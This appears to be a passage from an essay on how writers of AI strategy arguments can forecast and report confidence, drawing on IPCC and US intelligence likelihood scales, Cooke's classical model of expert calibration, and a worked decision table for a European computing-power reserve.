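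Snow was wrong to be certain of disaster, but he may have been right to be very worried, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests. If the true risk in 1960 was 99%, there was only a 1% chance of getting through the decade safely. That chance was 50% if the risk was 50%, and 90% if the risk was 10%. The safe decade is therefore strong evidence against Snow's certainty, because it was 50 times as likely if the risk was 50%. But it favours a risk of 10% over one of 50% by less than two to one.

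We also can't infer from this case how often technically trained people get politics wrong, since people remember it largely because such a confident forecast seemed to fail. It isn't entirely clear that it did fail. Snow predicted explosions only if the powers refused to limit their weapons, and the 1963 treaty was a limit of sorts. Warnings like his may even have helped bring the treaty about.

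### Forecasts that change what they predict

A political forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts if the right people read it. Suppose a catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and every 10 points of confidence in a widely believed warning reduce that chance by 7 points. A forecaster who says 80% brings the chance down to 24%. After many such cases, the forecaster will look very overconfident, even though they were right about what would have happened without the warnings. To be calibrated, the forecaster would have to say 47%, but that would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47% instead of 24%.

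Aschenbrenner calls the main claim of *Situational Awareness* "descriptive", but critics worry that telling Washington it is in a race for survival makes a race more likely. A 2023 study by the political scientist Nathan Sears gives this worry some support. He looked at attempts to get the great powers to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, global warming and the hole in the ozone layer. The attempts that failed did so when governments put national security first. A few, such as the one on the ozone layer, largely succeeded, so rivalry isn't inevitable.

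Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to score for a different reason. Suppose an arms race has a 10% chance if nobody predicts one, and every 10 points of confidence in an influential forecast add 8 points to that chance. A forecast of 10% then raises the chance to 18%, and a forecast of 90% raises it to 82%. Both forecasts are within 8 points of the resulting chance, so forecasters who disagree this widely could each build a respectable record.

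It is hard to say how much Aschenbrenner's essay has influenced events. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence circulated in Silicon Valley for years and reached the mainstream with the essay. A US congressional commission on China later recommended such a project, though it might have done so without the essay. The government's actions in June 2026 fit less well with the idea that the essay's prediction was self-fulfilling. They grew out of worries about hacking and a reported jailbreak, and they held American companies back instead of speeding them up.

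MAIM is both a forecast and a proposal, which makes it especially hard to score. If officials come to believe that sabotage is the default, they will prepare for it, and the forecast will look right even if it was wrong when Hendrycks and his co-authors made it. If alarm about MAIM instead persuades the two governments to promise not to attack each other's data centres, as Mazarr proposes, the forecast will look wrong.

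Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by giving separate probabilities for what happens if governments heed the warning and if they don't, much as Snow did. But only one of the two cases will occur, and most of these predictions concern events that will happen once or not at all. Someone who forecasts whether two governments will start an arms race over superintelligence will see only one result, which the forecast may have helped to cause.

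## How can a writer set and report confidence domain by domain?

Writers can say how likely they think each link in an argument is and how good the evidence for it is, even when an event can happen only once. Climate scientists and American intelligence analysts have rules for reporting both, and risk analysts have a method for testing experts before relying on their probabilities.

### The climate panel's two scales

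The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research that ranges from physics to policy, much as a long AI strategy argument ranges from computing to government. The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for all three IPCC working groups. The first is confidence, which describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The second is likelihood, a probability scale on which, for example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

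Two scales help because people might say "50%" both about a fair coin, which they understand perfectly, and about a foreign government's plans, which they know nothing about. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

They also tell authors to rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. Scientists might be very sure that four degrees of warming would ruin harvests in some region, but think it unlikely that the world will warm that much. In the 2026 survey, economists similarly forecast growth under different rates of AI progress.

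The working groups have used the scales inconsistently. In the fourth report, published in 2007, the physical-science group mostly stated likelihoods, the impacts group used both scales, and the third group described only evidence and agreement. In its guidance for that report, the IPCC had noted that the natural and social sciences use quite different kinds of information and analysis. The groups seem to have been right to give fewer probabilities as the subject moved from physics to policy, since otherwise they would have had to invent them. But readers then could not work out how likely a whole chain of findings was. The 2010 guidance didn't fully solve the problem, because author teams for the fifth report still related confidence to likelihood in different ways, often without explaining how.

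Readers also introduce errors when they interpret likelihood terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. A writer who calls both a stock-market dip and a nuclear war "unlikely" may therefore convey two different probabilities.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203. It also defines seven likelihood terms, but they don't match the IPCC's.

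| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

An AI strategy essay may have readers from both worlds, so the writer should print the number.

Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. They must state any assumption that the whole argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change their judgment. Stating such assumptions and indicators would improve most writing about AI strategy, whatever scale the writer uses.

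The confidence levels have been less successful. A research paper from National Intelligence University (2024), which the government released five years after its information cut-off, argues for refining or replacing them. Agencies disagreed about what made confidence high or low, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior officials asked what the terms meant. Analysts also struggled to keep the two measures apart, because source quality affects both. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a neater system in 1976, with percentages for judgments and letters for trust in the sources, but dropped it.

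In an invented example from the paper, an analyst says an invasion will "almost certainly" happen and then reports low confidence in that judgment. The paper rightly calls this nonsensical, because an analyst who trusts the evidence so little should not be almost certain.

A writer could define confidence more clearly as how far they think a probability might move after, say, another month of research. The probability that a fair coin lands heads would stay at 50%. A 50% estimate about a foreign government's plans could move a long way in either direction, so the writer could report "50%, but a specialist could easily move me to 10% or 90%".

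### Testing experts on their own field

A writer can follow all these rules and still be badly calibrated. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the classical model, a method that tests experts and then gives more weight to those who do well. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning, among other subjects. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure.

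Analysts first write calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts know them or soon will. For a study of vaccination in Europe in 2030, they might ask about figures that the World Health Organization is due to publish next month.

For each question, experts give a low value, a middle value and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. The three values mark out four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analysts count how many answers actually fell in each interval and calculate

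D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)]

where M is the number of questions, each s is the share of answers that fell in an interval, and each p is the share that should have. D is zero if they match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analysts approximate with a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom).

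With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the answers. If they contain three, two, two and three, six answers fall outside ranges that should miss only one in ten, and the expert scores about 0.002.

Experts could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the analysts also give an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. They multiply the two scores and usually drop anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. They weight the remaining experts in proportion to the product. A teaching example from TU Delft has three fictional experts and no cut-off.

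| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 43.4% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 56.6% |

Expert A has the highest information score and would probably sound the most authoritative, but gets almost no weight. Expert C gets more weight than Expert B because C is much more precise and still reasonably well calibrated.

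### Does the weighting work?

Researchers can seldom check the forecasts that decision-makers wanted, because the answers may take decades to arrive. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split each study's calibration questions, using 80% to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting on the product of the two scores in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, put the figure at 42 of 49.

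But the improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average, so someone who cares only about calibration has no reason here to prefer performance weights.

Some earlier tests found that performance weights had little or no advantage. One test removed a single question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in only nine of 14 studies. Colson and Cooke argue that this kind of test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the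 first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The method then seems to predict the missing tail badly, but the analyst caused the error by removing it. The argument is sound, though Cooke invented the method and has a stake in the result.

A strategy writer can get much of the benefit of weighting experts by performance without scoring anyone. Cooke and colleagues compared ways of getting a single best guess from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors about 1.65 times as large as the best performance-weighted method and 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights. This is a reason to ask reviewers for a range instead of a single number.

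A writer also has good reason not to choose experts by reputation. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a few studies, experts also ranked one another, and those rankings were negatively correlated with measured performance. Yet some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that members of the real panels differed much more than luck could explain.

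### Can a general-knowledge quiz do the job?

Someone who is well calibrated on a quiz about rivers and capital cities may not be well calibrated on other subjects. In 1988, Cooke and two colleagues found that experts' results on such almanac questions didn't predict their results in their own field. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on the almanac questions, but the experienced ones did much better on questions in their field.

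Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) found in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* that weighting experts by their answers to irrelevant questions worked about as well as weighting them by their answers to relevant ones. Neither method improved calibration compared with equal weights. Experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects. Hemming and colleagues recommend equal weights when analysts can't find relevant questions. So it is unclear how much harm irrelevant questions do, but neither study supports using a quiz to decide whom to trust on Chinese politics.

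Training on quizzes has limits too. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course that used general-knowledge questions. When the analysts gave 90% ranges for city populations, they started out overconfident and improved. When they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger, they started out underconfident and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, without making them better at knowing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but including one probably would not have shown that the course taught a general skill.

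Hanea and Nane mention a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. This matters for long AI strategy arguments because their links are mostly claims about dependence, such as what a government will do if AI reaches a certain level. Test questions for reviewers should therefore also ask about dependence. A panel on export controls could estimate how often past restrictions lasted more than a year when allies objected, and a separate panel could answer questions about AI performance. Reviewers can't be tested this way on a government's response to superintelligence, because there are no past cases to ask about.

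### A table for one argument

Muehlhauser, who re-examined the 1967 technology forecasts, also wrote Open Philanthropy's guidance on "reasoning transparency". He asks writers to start with their main conclusions, identify the most important considerations, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. A table can show most of this for a chain of claims.

Suppose a European government is considering building a reserve of computing power. The country's public services could switch to open-weight models running on it if the US government cut off access to American AI. The probabilities and reviewers below are invented.

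| Claim, given the earlier ones | Domain | Evidence | Track record | Probability | Reviewed by | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, public AI models can do a month's software work half the time | Model performance | METR's time horizons (27 hours in November 2026) | Trend lines mostly reliable | 90% | Two AI evaluators | Doubling time rises above nine months |
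| The country's public services come to depend on American models | Economics | Current contracts, AI companies' revenue | Mixed: revenue forecasts too low, a forecast of time saved too high | 60% | An economist | Ministries choose local suppliers |
| Washington cuts them off for at least a month by 2030 | US politics | A 19-day withdrawal of two models in June 2026 | Aschenbrenner right about intervention, wrong so far about its form | 25% | A trade lawyer, who says 10–40% | A court limits export controls on models |
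| Open-weight models can do the same work | Model performance | Best ones only months behind | Aschenbrenner wrongly expected a wide gap | 70% | Hospital engineers | The gap exceeds a year |
| Officials switch over in time | Public administration | Experience with other emergency reserves | None | 60% | Nobody yet | A practice switch fails |

The product of the five probabilities is 5.7%. Suppose the reserve costs €1 billion, saves €15 billion if all five claims hold, and is worthless otherwise. The expected saving is about €0.85 billion, so the writer should recommend against building the reserve.

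Suppose new benchmark results make the first claim certain. The total rises only to 6.3% and the expected saving to €0.95 billion, so the recommendation stays the same. If instead the lawyer persuades the writer to raise the third probability from 25% to 40%, the total becomes 9.1%, the expected saving is €1.36 billion, and the writer should recommend the reserve.

The recommendation changes when the third probability passes about 29%. A writer who has spent months on AI trends and an afternoon on export law should therefore spend the next week on export law. The last row deserves attention too, because nobody has reviewed it and raising its probability from 60% to 80% would also justify the reserve.

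Reviewers should give their own figures before they see the writer's. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people anchor on earlier estimates. A reviewer who sees "25%" in the draft may answer "30%" without considering 5% or 60%.

Some claims won't resolve for decades, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest two ways to get feedback sooner. One is to choose several early indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. The other is reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other's median answer and find out within days how close they came. This rewards careful thought about questions that nobody can score yet. But it measures agreement among good forecasters, who have agreed with one another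 and still underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes.

### False precision and paralysis

One objection to such a table is that "25%" looks like a measurement when it is a guess. Critics of the intelligence agencies' confidence levels made the same complaint. The objection has some force because readers remember numbers and forget the hedges around them, and multiplying five guesses gives a total that looks like the result of a calculation. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly agree, advising that when scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without assigning a confidence level.

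But anyone who recommends the reserve while accepting the other four figures is assuming that the chance of a cut-off is above 29%, even if they don't give a number. Judging whether the chance is above 29% is also easier than estimating it exactly. The lawyer's range of 10–40% gives an expected saving of between €0.34 billion and €1.36 billion, and the cost of the reserve falls within that range. An honest writer would therefore report that the decision depends on a political question that the evidence doesn't settle.

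A writer can fill in the table within a day by marking some rows "nobody yet" and using wider ranges for them. The other objection is that governments can't wait for an expert on every link, especially when AI capabilities double several times a year. That would be a good reason to reject a rule that specialists must approve every row before anyone acts, but the table doesn't need such a rule. ODNI likewise requires analysts to deliver their work in time to be useful, and not to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong.

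A full expert panel takes longer, but not years. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 calibration questions and a workshop of a day or more for a study with up to 35 questions of interest. Finding good calibration questions for the political rows would probably be the hardest part.

The writer can also estimate how long waiting would leave the country unprotected. If the reserve takes two years to build, a government that waits until 2029 for certainty will have no protection until 2031. It could instead pay a few million euros now for a design, a review of the export law and a practice switch at one hospital. These steps would improve the two weakest rows of the table and shorten the delay if it later decides to build the reserve.
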